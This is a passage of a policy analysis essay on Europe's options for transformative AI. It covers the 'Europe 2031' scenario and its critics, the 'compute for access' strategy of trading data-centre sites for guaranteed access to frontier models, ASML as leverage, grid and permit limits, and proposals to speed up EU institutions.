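| 2030 | The leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. Unemployment and French debt rise, and the euro comes under pressure. |
| 2031 | The US demands control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or face isolation. |

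The story assumes that AI will have at least the impact of the industrial revolution, but within years, that followers won't be able to catch up cheaply, and that the US will be willing to withhold AI from its allies. On the second assumption, its authors argue that efficient methods like DeepSeek's don't replace computing power, because a laboratory with more chips can use the same methods and has a better chance of finding new ones. On the third, Caudron notes in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that the story came out one day before the US cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The US reversed that decision within three weeks, whereas in the story the rationing continues long enough to give it a growing economic advantage.

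The authors describe Europe's current response as 10 to 100 times too small. They recommend massive investment in computing, partly with American cloud companies, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. They propose a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and labour laws like Denmark's, which make it easier to dismiss workers but give unemployed people generous support and retraining. They also recommend building on Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI, and offering voters an attractive vision of what AI could do for society.

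Juijn told Science|Business that the Commission's plan to triple data centre capacity would probably be "too little, too late". The Commission expects the expansion to cost €200 billion by 2036. Juijn said the largest American cloud companies were spending that much on AI data centres in a single quarter.

The alternative would be enormous. According to Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, the authors want Europe to host 15% of the world's AI computing by 2031, which on their assumptions would require 55 gigawatts of capacity. Europe has about 2 gigawatts today. Running continuously, the new sites would use

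55 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 TWh a year,

more than all the electricity Germany consumed in 2024. Capacity would have to nearly double every year for five years, compared with growth of at most about 25% a year under the Commission's plan.

### Where its critics disagree

Few of the scenario's critics defend the EU's record. Frederike also finds European policy too slow and indecisive, but objects that the story shows only the harm from ignoring rapid AI progress, not the harm from preparing for progress that does not come. In that case, Europe might needlessly spend billions, weaken protections for workers and become more dependent on three American cloud companies.

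This objection has some force because the story depends on many assumptions all being true. If there were five independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. But the assumptions are connected, since very fast AI progress would make several of them more likely. Some of the recommendations could also be worthwhile even if much of the story never happened.

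One disputed assumption is that the leading laboratories will keep their advantage. Frederike cites estimates from Epoch AI that other models now trail the frontier by three to four months on average, down from as much as one to two years in 2023–24. If followers stay that close and keep publishing their models, a European company could run one on its own servers and do without frontier models for many purposes. This is not possible in the scenario, where the US and China ban open frontier models. But the followers include several Chinese laboratories, so this route could replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones.

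Critics also dispute whether American data centres in Europe would make it safer. Von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, points out that American companies already control 70% of the region's cloud infrastructure. Von Thun argues that expanding their share would let Washington switch off more of it, and that no European law could prevent this. The plot partly supports this criticism, since the US halves Europe's computing allocation in 2029 as a routine response to scarcity. Juijn told Science|Business that European-owned sites would be better but were no longer realistic, and that Europe needed an interim solution while it built its own cloud industry.

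The two sides also disagree about how much American companies need European customers. Von Thun cites a calculation that AI companies selling only in the US would have to earn an average of $2,400 a month from each of 70 million white-collar workers, or about $2 trillion a year, which von Thun considers highly unlikely. On this view, Europe can demand good terms just by threatening to close its market. Juijn, however, expects computing power to become so scarce that American companies would have little reason to keep serving Europeans.

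Which of them is right depends on whether AI companies run short of customers or of chips. A laboratory with spare capacity would lose revenue if it lost Europe, but one whose chips are all in use could sell the same capacity to an American bank or use it for its own research. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission its cyber model while Anthropic was still holding back, which suggests that at least one leading company still wanted European business. That could change if building the next model became the most profitable use of the current one.

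In *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, Weiler (2026) is more concerned about the use of fiction. A different story could have shown Europe lowering its environmental standards for data centres and American companies remaining as powerful as before. Weiler thinks both stories are defensible, but that a gripping plot discourages readers from asking why they are being told one and not the other. A commenter replied that the scenario was a fire alarm, not a fire-safety report, and had probably led to more debate. Weiler partly agreed, but worried that many people would read the story and skip the more careful material published with it.

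The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports another complaint, that the story neglects AI safety. In their explanatory notes, the authors write that there is a serious chance of advanced AI going badly wrong, at worst causing human extinction. They focused on sovereignty because they believe a weak Europe could do nothing about such risks. Weiler answers that the method matters too. If a European building programme gave the leading laboratories more computing power, it could speed up the development that the authors consider dangerous. The authors do not settle how large that effect would be.

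### "Already next year"

Von der Leyen's remark in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning "already next year" caused a separate argument over evidence. On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking her to withdraw the remark. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) says the signatories came from North America and Europe, including the UK, and that they warned such hype could lead to harmful policy changes.

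The scientists objected mainly to von der Leyen's sources. After a lengthy process, the Commission had disclosed that her statement relied on remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to the text of the letter in peberanek (2025), *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. The signatories called these remarks marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they also asked von der Leyen to have the companies' claims properly evaluated and to seek impartial scientific evidence. No public reply or retraction from the Commission is known.

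The scientists had a good point about the sources. The three executives profit if governments expect rapid progress, and the Commission could have used published surveys and forecasts that showed a wide range of dates. But a forecast from a biased source can still be right. *Europe 2031* argues that people should scrutinise what AI executives say without dismissing it, because the executives' predictions have proved far more accurate than those of European sceptics.

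Whether von der Leyen was right depends partly on wording. She said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which is a weaker claim than saying it would match it, and there is no agreed test for either. By late 2026 the best models could complete many software tasks that take a skilled person two working days, but METR still found them weaker at work that required judgement. Her expectation looks much more reasonable now than it did to the signatories in 2025. It was still a poor basis for a budget that will run until 2034, because she gave one date without indicating how uncertain it was.

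### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Other critics think the speed at which people adopt AI matters more than the speed at which it improves. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their version of this view "AI as normal technology". As Frederike summarises it, even transformative technologies spread slowly, unevenly and with friction. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise their work around electric motors, even though the motors were clearly useful. If AI spreads similarly, a European government that takes three years to write a good retraining programme may still be in time.

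The evidence so far is mixed. Coding agents have sold very quickly, while surveys disagree about whether AI agents make office work more productive.

Slow adoption also protects Europe from only some of the effects of AI. An accounting firm that waits five years to automate its work gives its staff five years to adjust, but an attacker could use the newest model against its network next week. AI laboratories can use new models in their own research almost immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere might not slow frontier development much.

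By contrast, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cited by Negele and colleagues, found from earlier technologies that the ability to spread a general-purpose technology through an economy often determines which countries gain from it, and can matter more than inventing it. He recommends training many more people to install and adapt AI, supporting organisations that help smaller firms, agreeing on compatible standards, and giving companies reliable access to cloud computing and industry data.

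Europe is not obviously far behind in AI adoption. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 80% of respondents in Europe and 82% in North America said their organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. Official statistics give a much lower figure for the EU, where 13.5% of firms used AI in 2024. An American survey found that about 8% of firms used AI to produce goods or services over two weeks in April 2025. These surveys asked different questions, so the results are not directly comparable. Anthropic's data on the use of its own products show the US clearly ahead of France and Germany, but other companies' customers may behave differently.

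AI use also varies widely within Europe. In 2024, 24% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 4% of Romanian firms, and 41% of large EU firms did, compared with 11% of small ones. If Ding is right, raising AI use among Romanian suppliers towards Danish levels could do more for Europe's economy than training another large model. Yet the Commission set aside about €1 billion for Apply AI, which promotes adoption, while the gigafactories could receive up to €10 billion in public money. The comparison is imperfect, because a small firm that rents computing time from a gigafactory benefits from both.

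Caudron takes the argument furthest and wants Europe to leave the frontier race and concentrate on the models most useful to people and companies. Von Thun similarly expects cheaper and slightly weaker models to be enough for most everyday work. This is plausible for invoices, translation or customer service. If the best available substitute is three to four months behind, and METR's horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, the substitute can handle tasks a little more than half as long as the frontier model can. Many firms would accept that for a lower price, but a bank defending itself against an attacker with the newest model might not.

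The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, questions whether wider use of AI is the right goal. It argues that neither small policy changes nor large investments in a predetermined kind of innovation will benefit the public, and that Europe should first decide what sort of digital future it wants. For example, a hospital might serve its patients better by hiring nurses than by buying an AI system. The disagreement is as much about values as about forecasts, so better evidence on the speed of AI progress would not resolve it.

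### What is worth doing if AGI comes late?

People who want Europe to prepare often reply that preparation would be worthwhile even if AGI took decades, which is true of only some measures. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* applies a version of this test by selecting policies that perform well in five different scenarios.

Suppose a measure costs *C*. It brings a benefit of *E* if AGI arrives early and a smaller benefit of *L* if it arrives late, and the probability of an early arrival is *p*. On average, the measure is worth its cost if

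pE + (1 − p)L > C.

If *L* alone is greater than *C*, the measure is worthwhile whatever the date of AGI, and governments do not need to agree on a forecast. If *L* is smaller than *C*, the measure pays only if

p > (C − L) / (E − L).

As an invented example, suppose a €100 billion programme would bring benefits worth €200 billion if AGI came early but only €40 billion if it came late. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of early AGI were above 60/160, or 37.5%. The example shows why someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can agree about hiring but disagree about data centres.

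| Measure | Benefit if AGI arrives around 2030 | Benefit if it arrives much later | Worthwhile either way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More technical staff at the AI Office and national agencies | Earlier warning of dangerous abilities | Better supervision of existing models | Yes |
| Basic cybersecurity in hospitals, utilities and public bodies | Fewer weaknesses for AI to exploit | Protection against ordinary attacks | Yes |
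| Help for firms that want to use AI | Stronger position against foreign competitors | Productivity gains from existing tools | Probably, if the tools work well |
| Agreements on access to frontier models | Less risk of a sudden cut-off | Some protection in trade disputes | Yes, if Europe gives up little in return |
| Faster permits and a stronger electricity grid | Quicker construction of data centres | Power for factories, heating and electric cars | Mostly, if environmental checks stay adequate |
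| Easier dismissal with generous support for unemployed people | Faster adoption and help for displaced workers | Uncertain; workers lose some protection | Disputed |
| 55 gigawatts of AI data centres | Possibly large, if Europe can also get the models | Much smaller, with a risk of idle chips and heavy debt | No |

Hiring more staff is the easiest step to justify. At an assumed €150,000 each, 100 more specialists would cost the AI Office €15 million a year, less than a thousandth of the €20 billion that the Commission wants InvestAI to raise for AI infrastructure. They would have plenty of work even if AI progress stopped, because more than 30 developers already have to answer the office's questions about their models.

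Very large spending on computing fails the test because its value depends heavily on how AI develops. Negele and colleagues warn that hundreds of billions of euros for data centres and energy could be wasted if the technology changed direction. AI chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear. Frederike adds that the computing capacity in *Europe 2031* would mostly serve models owned by a few American companies, so Europe would bear much of the risk while shareholders elsewhere might receive much of the profit.

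A financial crash would not prove the sceptics right. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have warned of a sharp fall in AI-related investments, which could leave many data centres half empty. But Negele and colleagues note that the internet still changed society after the dotcom crash, and that AGI could likewise arrive fairly soon after an AI bubble burst. Europe might then be able to buy computing power cheaply, if its governments and companies still had money to spend.

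Governments can reduce the risk by splitting a large project into stages. Land, permits and grid connections take years to arrange and keep much of their value, while chips are expensive and soon out of date. A government could prepare sites for several gigawatts now and wait to commit to the chips until it knows more about demand, prices and access to models. If chips became scarce in the meantime, it might have to wait longer or pay more for them, but that would be a much smaller setback than finding out in 2030 that the site still needed four years of permits.

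## What does a strategy written for transformative AI by 2030 propose?

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, the blueprint that Schnitzer's group published on 14 September 2026, proposes that European countries offer foreign laboratories places to build data centres in return for guaranteed access to the laboratories' best models. Europe would bargain with land, permits and grid connections, which take years to arrange. According to Nič, the group itself calls this arrangement managed dependence.

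### Who wrote it, and how

Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and Privitera started the project. Its senior council has 14 members, including the Nobel Prize-winning economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yoshua Bengio. A separate group of research leads ran the drafting between May and September 2026, and the council reviewed their drafts. Some authors used generative AI for literature searches, reference checks and early drafts.

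A few people from industry, including Anton Osika of the Swedish software company Lovable, could comment but had no vote or veto. When contributors disagreed about the content, Privitera decided. The strategy is neither official policy nor a consensus document, so Acemoglu and Bengio may not support every recommendation. Privitera's think tank, the KIRA Center, is small. Nič found in the German lobbying register that it received just under €200,000 in donations last year.

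The strategy shares some authors with *Europe 2031*. AIDAQ notes that Philip Fox, one of the research leads, co-wrote both. Michiel Bakker, a member of the senior council, did too.

The group left out several large subjects that it considers urgent, including military AI, the environment, the distribution of gains from AI, and how best to support adoption. Anyone who thinks, like Ding, that adoption largely determines which countries gain from a technology will need a second strategy that covers adoption.

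### Four contestable premises

The recommendations are for a world where transformative AI arrives by the end of the decade. Nič reports that the case for them rests on four premises, which the authors describe as contestable. The table shows which main proposals would lose most of their justification if each premise were false.

| Premise | What falls if it is false | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|
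| Transformative AI may come within a few years | The 2030 deadline and the scale of the building programme | Faster permits, more technical staff, better cybersecurity |
| Access to the best models will then be essential for sovereignty and prosperity | Trading land and power for access | Cybersecurity, and data centres that run cheaper models |
| Europe has not secured that access | Paying for a guarantee | Data centres that are profitable anyway, and safety testing |
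| Europe will therefore depend on foreign governments and companies | An alliance to bargain with them | Most measures that Europe can take at home |

Forecasters disagree widely about the first premise, and laboratories could also choose to slow down. trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development the weekend before the strategy came out, with support from the heads of OpenAI and xAI. A spokesman for Germany's digital minister said halting development in Europe was not viable.

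The strategy's case against waiting is that it will be too late to start preparing once transformative AI arrives, because data centres take years to build and institutions change even more slowly. This is a better argument for cheap precautions than for very expensive ones, since governments cannot afford to prepare fully for every serious event that might come suddenly.

The best evidence for the second premise is what customers pay. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $4 billion to $100 billion in two years, while European developers earn less than 2% as much. Customers prefer the leading models at current prices, but they may not need them, and many might switch to a cheaper model if they had to. If good substitutes become freely available, Europe will need cybersecurity even more, because attackers will have them too.

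Events in 2026 support the third premise, though not completely. The June restriction cut European customers off from two Anthropic models for 19 days, but by September ENISA was testing models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Europe usually had access, but no guarantee of it. The authors expect access to become less reliable because computing capacity is scarce and laboratories may put domestic customers first, by choice or on their government's orders. China is considering similar restrictions on its own models.

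The fourth premise mostly follows from the second and third. The main exception would be if Europe could develop frontier AI itself. It could then need the best models and lack secure access to foreign ones without depending on anyone else's decisions.

### The cost of a European frontier laboratory

Nič reports that the group considered that option and estimated that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, or roughly €270 billion a year. European countries have agreed to set up a joint public-private laboratory for frontier models, the European Future AI Lab, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at just over €1 billion, which would cover about a day and a half of spending at the rate the group estimated.

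The strategy says a half-hearted attempt would probably be "the worst of all possible paths". One reason may be that, by its account, the market pays a hundred times as much for American frontier models as for those of a European "fast follower", so a company that spends heavily and finishes slightly behind may recover very little of its costs.

The €800 billion estimate is for matching today's leaders, presumably with similar methods. A small laboratory could still be worth funding if it explored a different approach, as the teams in Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge are doing, or trained researchers who would otherwise leave. Funding one would be a poor choice if governments expected €1 billion to buy independence from American models. The strategy also covers domestic development, but it concentrates on access to foreign models because a European project would cost so much.

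### Three pillars and five first steps

The strategy has three pillars: access to frontier AI, economic strength and safety. The safety pillar covers threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. The pillars overlap. A new data centre, for example, might strengthen Europe's bargaining position and its economy, but it would also be another target for attackers.

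Stanciuc reports that the group named five things for Brussels to do first and wants decisions on them this year. They are probably the five that trend.at singles out from more than 40 recommendations:

- form an alliance of member states to secure supply chains;
- bring leading AI expertise and technology into European institutions;
- make it easier to build AI data centres;
- protect critical infrastructure against threats from AI;
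- make Europe the world market leader in testing and safety technology.

Hiring and cybersecurity can start soonest because they need money and management more than new laws. Germany took a step in this direction in June 2026, when its National Security Council announced an AI Security Institute, according to Grimm's *Getting frontier access*. Making construction easier depends partly on the Cloud and AI Development Act, which Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on, and partly on local planning offices.

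The fifth step depends on AI safety becoming an industry. A European company might, for example, sell software that checks whether an AI agent in a power plant stays within its instructions. The AI Act gives such companies some customers in Europe. But the best tests require access to the newest models, so this step also depends on the first pillar.

### Compute for access

The central proposal is a trade called "compute for access". RAND Europe (2025) had already suggested a version of the idea in July 2025, when it advised the Commission to stop betting on sovereignty at every level of the technology and pursue "strategic indispensability" instead. The EU would build infrastructure that other countries' AI industries need, so that it could negotiate continued access to computing power and frontier models.

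As Nič describes the newer proposal, it would work in three steps.

1. The host country offers a site, a grid connection, electricity and a fast permit. France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal have cheap electricity. Germany and Poland have old industrial sites whose connections can already carry gigawatts.
2. The laboratory builds a data centre there and signs a contract guaranteeing access to its models on the same level as customers in its home country. The guarantee includes restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos.
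3. If the laboratory breaks its promise, it loses its favourable electricity supply. In an extreme case it could lose the chips, which would go to other users.

The third step is meant to make the contract enforceable, because a promise made in California is hard to enforce from Warsaw, but a data centre worth tens of billions of euros can't be moved out of Poland.

Suppose an American laboratory builds a one-gigawatt site at a former Polish coal plant in 2028. A year later, the laboratory develops a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in banking software and shares it with 50 American companies. Under the contract, Polish banks could apply for access on the same terms, but Estonian banks could do so only if the contract covered them too. This is one reason for countries to negotiate together. Another is that a laboratory negotiating separately with Poland and France could choose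 whichever asked for less.

How much a host could reasonably ask for depends on what the laboratory gains by building in Europe. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the US or China, according to a Commission report cited by McNeil (2026) in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. But the price matters little for AI. ECFR's *Tomorrow's market today* calculates that a megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025, and that using it to run the newest AI chips could bring in about $8,540 in rental revenue at Amazon's list prices. If American electricity costs a third as much as European, a laboratory saves about $63 per megawatt-hour by staying in the US, or 0.7% of that revenue.

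Over a year, this saving equals less than three days of revenue. Large customers pay less than list prices, but even at half those prices the saving would equal less than a week of revenue. A host that can connect a site six months sooner therefore offers something far more valuable than cheap power. For the same reason, charging a laboratory more for electricity would do little to punish it. A host would have to cut off the power or take the chips to do serious harm.

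A promise to treat European customers the same as those in a laboratory's home country still lets the laboratory keep its best model for its own research, because neither group gets it. A right to buy access is also worth less if there is too little capacity to serve everyone, so a careful host would also ask for a fixed amount of computing time, perhaps on chips at the site.

### Fifteen percent of a growing total

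Europe would have to build much more to have enough to trade. Stanciuc reports that the group wants to raise its share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. According to Nič, two American sites (Stargate in Texas and the Anthropic and Amazon campus in Indiana) will together have more capacity than all of Europe. A single campus in Malaysia will have about a third as much as Europe, even counting Britain and Norway.

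Tripling a share is harder than tripling capacity, because other countries are building too. If the world total grows by a factor of *g*, Europe's capacity has to grow by a factor of

0.15g / 0.05 = 3g.

Ignoring old chips that go out of use, Europe's share of all the new capacity in the world would have to be

(0.15g − 0.05) / (g − 1).

| Growth in world capacity by 2030 | Growth Europe needs | Share of the world's new capacity |
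|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 35% |
| 2 times | 6 times | 25% |
| 4 times | 12 times | 18% |
| 8 times | 24 times | 16% |

The last row is probably closest to what the group expects. Schnitzer says Europe needs another 45 gigawatts for data centres by 2030, according to trend.at. Europe has about 2 gigawatts of AI capacity now, and if that is 5% of the total, the world has about 40. Adding 45 gigawatts would give Europe 47, which would be 15% of the world total if that total grew to about 313 gigawatts, almost eight times what it is today. European capacity would have to more than double every year for four years. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different sources, which may not count capacity in the same way.

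Unlike the EU's existing plans, a target set as a share of world capacity adjusts to the pace of AI. If the boom ended and world capacity only doubled, Europe would need 12 gigawatts instead of 47. In 2025, RAND Europe recommended setting targets this way. But the people who plan power lines need a specific figure years in advance, and no European government controls how much the US and China build.

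Schnitzer puts the investment needed at about €1.3 trillion, or €29 billion per gigawatt. The total is more than 40 times the €30 billion of public and private money that the Commission hopes to raise for gigafactories. In November 2026 von der Leyen said Europe's computing capacity needed at least €500 billion of investment, though EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* notes that this is a stated need and not an EU funding goal.

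The strategy rules out a European laboratory as too expensive at €800 billion but includes a €1.3 trillion investment, because American laboratories and cloud companies would pay much of the larger sum. Schnitzer says European companies cannot raise the money alone and wants the EU to attract more investment from abroad. The American companies already have customers for the computing power. They would also own much of what they built, so Europe would control less than 15% of the world's capacity even if it hosted that much.

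### Could Washington override the contract?

The US government could still forbid an American company to supply its models to Europeans, even if the company had promised to supply them. A European court might award compensation, but it could not make the company break American law, and the contract might excuse a failure to deliver caused by a government order. According to Science|Business, the Commission reached a similar conclusion about cloud services in its proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act, writing that "sovereign" products from American companies leave customers exposed to foreign laws and possible disruption.

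A simple promise of equal treatment might have done little to help Europe during the June restriction. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so Europe would have had little reason to complain of unequal treatment until the last four days, when certain American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5.

According to the strategy, the data centre gives Europe leverage. In principle, this could deter Washington as well as the company from cutting Europe off, because a US order to do so would put American chips worth hundreds of billions of euros at risk. American companies would have a strong reason to lobby against such an order.

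But that threat would be hard to carry out. A government that cut off the power would also disconnect any Europeans who relied on the site. Seizing the chips would give it computing power but not the laboratory's models, and would make other investors warier. The US could respond by stopping sales of new chips. The threat would also weaken as the chips aged, since the laboratory would have less to lose after a few years. So compute for access looks more useful against a company that finds it profitable to neglect Europe than against an American government that has decided to cut Europe off.

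Europe would need a fallback for that case. The Record reports that the Commission's July cybersecurity plan includes a blueprint with contingency measures in case a provider or foreign government withdraws a model. Compute for access could support such a plan if the contracts let the host run other models on the site's chips during a cut-off. These models would be weaker, but hospitals and power companies could keep working.

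### ASML as leverage

The proposed alliance's strongest asset would be ASML's chipmaking machines, but Negele and colleagues warned that threatening to withhold them could provoke a more damaging American response. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's Expert Forum has called for a clear assessment of Europe's leverage.

A ban on ASML's sales would also be slow to work, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have. It would mostly reduce the number of chips available a year or more later, while an American order can cut off a model in a day. ASML could disrupt chip production sooner by withdrawing maintenance, but that would damage its customers' trust for much longer than the dispute lasted.

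A ban would also hit the wrong companies first, because the most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and Europe needs those chips for its own data centres. ASML would suffer badly too, since nearly all of its income depends on the customers that Europe might want to threaten. It recently said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe so far that year, according to DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*.

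A threat would therefore probably backfire, but Europe could use ASML less confrontationally. The US has repeatedly asked the Netherlands to restrict sales to China. Next time, the Dutch government, backed by other European countries, could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return. In *Europe 2031*, the Netherlands agrees to a US request and gets nothing. An alliance that had settled its demands beforehand would have a better chance of getting that access, although the other members might have to compensate the Netherlands, which would bear the cost if China retaliated.

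### Power and permits by 2030

The bargain also works only if the data centres open. A site that takes 18 months to build, as the gigafactories do, has to start construction by mid-2029 to be running at the end of 2030. A company that applied in December 2026 would therefore need its permits within 30 months, but developers often wait more than 48. At that pace, almost no project that begins now would count towards the 2030 target.

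This is why old industrial sites are important to the plan. A closed steelworks may already have a grid connection big enough for a data centre and neighbours who are used to heavy industry. Projects that already have permits could also help. But 45 gigawatts would require dozens of sites of a gigawatt or more, and developers will take the best ones first.

Running 45 gigawatts continuously would use about 390 terawatt-hours a year, not far short of Germany's total electricity consumption. *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) describes grid capacity as the main bottleneck even without such a programme. Data centres could already account for about 10% of the growth in EU electricity demand to 2030, competing with housing, industry and the switch to electric power.

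Kapoor also thinks host countries get too little in return, because data centres create few jobs. One planned German site will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ about 120 people. If a household uses 3,300 kilowatt-hours a year, 45 gigawatts would power about 200 such sites, which would employ about 24,000 people. The investment would be more than €50 million per permanent job, though construction would employ many more people for a few years.

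Kapoor wants developers to help pay for the grid, add renewable generation, and open publicly funded computing to researchers and smaller firms. These are reasonable demands, but a host that also wants access to frontier models is asking for a second concession in return for the same site. How much it can get depends on how badly laboratories need the site. In September 2026, DCD reported that Loudoun County in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, had voted to pause new applications. If more American communities do the same, laboratories will need Europe more. But European communities might object for similar reasons, and they would bear the noise and the power lines while the access went mostly to banks, ministries and software companies elsewhere.

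### Is access the right thing to bargain for?

Nič welcomes the strategy as unusually sober and calls it an openly admitted plan B, because it does not promise a European ChatGPT. Europe would still carry some of the risk. If AI demand collapsed halfway through the building programme, foreign companies would take much of the loss, but European taxpayers and electricity customers could still have to pay for unneeded power lines.

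Before the strategy appeared, Frederike had raised a broader concern that, in private meetings about *Europe 2031*, the question had moved within weeks from how Europe could become sovereign to how it could get frontier models "no matter the cost". Frederike doubted that this was a real consensus. It is also a bad starting point for a negotiation, because a government that believes it must have access on any terms will probably accept bad ones. Trading compute for access is a more disciplined approach, since a host can compare offers and refuse a poor one.

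Grimm argues that European security agencies and armed forces need American frontier models, and that the new AI security institutes should help to obtain them. Grimm opposes rules that would make governments buy European AI, arguing that officials would end up with worse systems. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has advocated such rules, and his company would profit from them. But without some large European customers, there may be no European developer to fall back on when a foreign model becomes unavailable. Governments could use European models for routine work and the best available model for jobs like cyber defence.

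## What could make European institutions respond faster?

Trading compute for access would depend on planning offices, ministries and EU institutions that have often been slow. Proposals for speeding them up would help officials understand new AI sooner, make decisions quicker, or get approved projects running faster. Many come from Negele and colleagues, the Centre for Future Generations, and *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025), a Tony Blair Institute paper with a foreword by former prime ministers Tony Blair, Sanna Marin and Matteo Renzi. Von der Leyen has also backed the opposite approach of slowing frontier AI down.

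The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from a decision to go ahead.

| Delay | Proposal | Author | Legal basis | Likely time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | AGI Preparedness Report | Negele and colleagues | None needed; the Commission president can ask for one | 6 months to write |
| Understanding | Near-industry pay for AI specialists | Centre for Future Generations | EU staff rules | Months under existing exceptions; 1 to 2 years if the law has to change |
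| Decisions | Coalitions of willing states | *Europe in the Age of AI* | Agreements between governments, or "enhanced cooperation" under the EU treaties | Months for a joint position; years for a joint body |
| Decisions | Capability triggers | Adapted from AI companies' safety policies | A Commission protocol that uses AI Act powers | 3 to 6 months |
| Decisions | Emergency economic measures | Existing power | Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Weeks |
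| Delivery | Special zones for data centres | Centre for Future Generations | National planning law, or a new EU law | About a year to designate nationally; more than two years through EU law |
| Delivery | Fast-track approval of AI products | *Europe in the Age of AI* | Laws on medical devices, energy, finance and other sectors | 1 to 3 years |
| Delivery | Budget money held back for later decisions | No single author | Multiannual Financial Framework and yearly budgets | From 2028 |
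| All of these | Slower frontier development | Dario Amodei, then von der Leyen | No EU power to set the pace; some help from competition law and the AI Act | Weeks, if the companies agree |

### Understanding AI sooner

In December 2025 Negele and colleagues urged Commission President von der Leyen to request an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally delivered within six months. Their model was the Draghi report on competitiveness, which she announced in September 2023 and Draghi delivered a year later with the help of 11 Commission officials and many outside academics. An AGI team would also need technical researchers, including people now working at frontier laboratories. Negele and colleagues think its leader should be free to pay them several times normal EU salaries.

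The team would specify who should do what by when, which the EU's yearly foresight reports usually don't include. It would also sort uses of AI by how much control Europe needs over them. For example, a military planning system might have to run entirely on European models and machines, while a hospital's scheduling system might use an American model under a guaranteed contract, and a museum's chatbot could use whatever is cheapest.

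Governments might ignore an AGI report. The EU fully implemented only 11.2% of Draghi's recommendations in the first year, and at that rate, implementing them all would take almost nine years. If the AGI report made 40 recommendations and fared equally well, governments would fully implement four or five of them in the first year.

Negele and colleagues reply that mistakes would be very expensive and that there might be no time to correct them. They also argue that AGI would affect economic, social, foreign and security policy at once, so separate plans could clash, and that the technical details need expert study. These are good reasons to think before spending, but they don't explain why governments would follow the advice. Blair, Marin and Renzi blame heads of government for the poor record. They say finance and energy ministers guard national powers because prime ministers have not made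 clear what is at stake. If they are right, governments would be more likely to act on an AGI report if national leaders promised beforehand to decide on a short list of measures when the European Council received it.

The Commission is not known to have taken up the proposal. If von der Leyen asked for a report now, it would arrive around June 2027, leaving five to eleven months of Snabe's window. His blueprint and *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* already cover industry, computing and access to models, so a new team could work faster by concentrating on what they leave out, such as military AI.

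Regular briefings take less work than a large report, and the AI Office has started giving them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later, national representatives on the AI Board received a similar briefing and an overview of the transformative AI strategy from one of its authors. The Board expects to meet again in early March. At the median pace of early 2026, each leading laboratory will release one or two models between the two Board meetings, so a short monthly note would be more useful than a talk at each meeting.

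Officials also need colleagues who can interpret a test result. The Centre for Future Generations rates hiring AI experts at near-industry pay as very urgent, because its other recommendations depend on having such people in government. To fully copy the technical pay allowance at the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU would have to change its staff rules, which requires agreement from Parliament and the Council. The existing rules already let the Commission negotiate the pay of part-time "special advisers" individually and make exceptions to the requirement that staff be EU citizens.

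Higher pay for a few specialists might annoy colleagues with similar responsibilities, but that seems tolerable for a few dozen posts. People who move between laboratories and regulators can also have conflicts of interest. Fixed-term contracts, published financial interests and a waiting period before anyone returns to a company they supervised would reduce these conflicts.

Plans for the rest of the Commission's staff are slower. In October 2026, a group chaired by Catherine Day, once the Commission's most senior official, recommended that the Commission appoint AI officers by mid-2027. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that two or three volunteer departments would test AI tools by the end of 2027. A leading laboratory would release about six models between the recommendation and that deadline.

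### Deciding sooner

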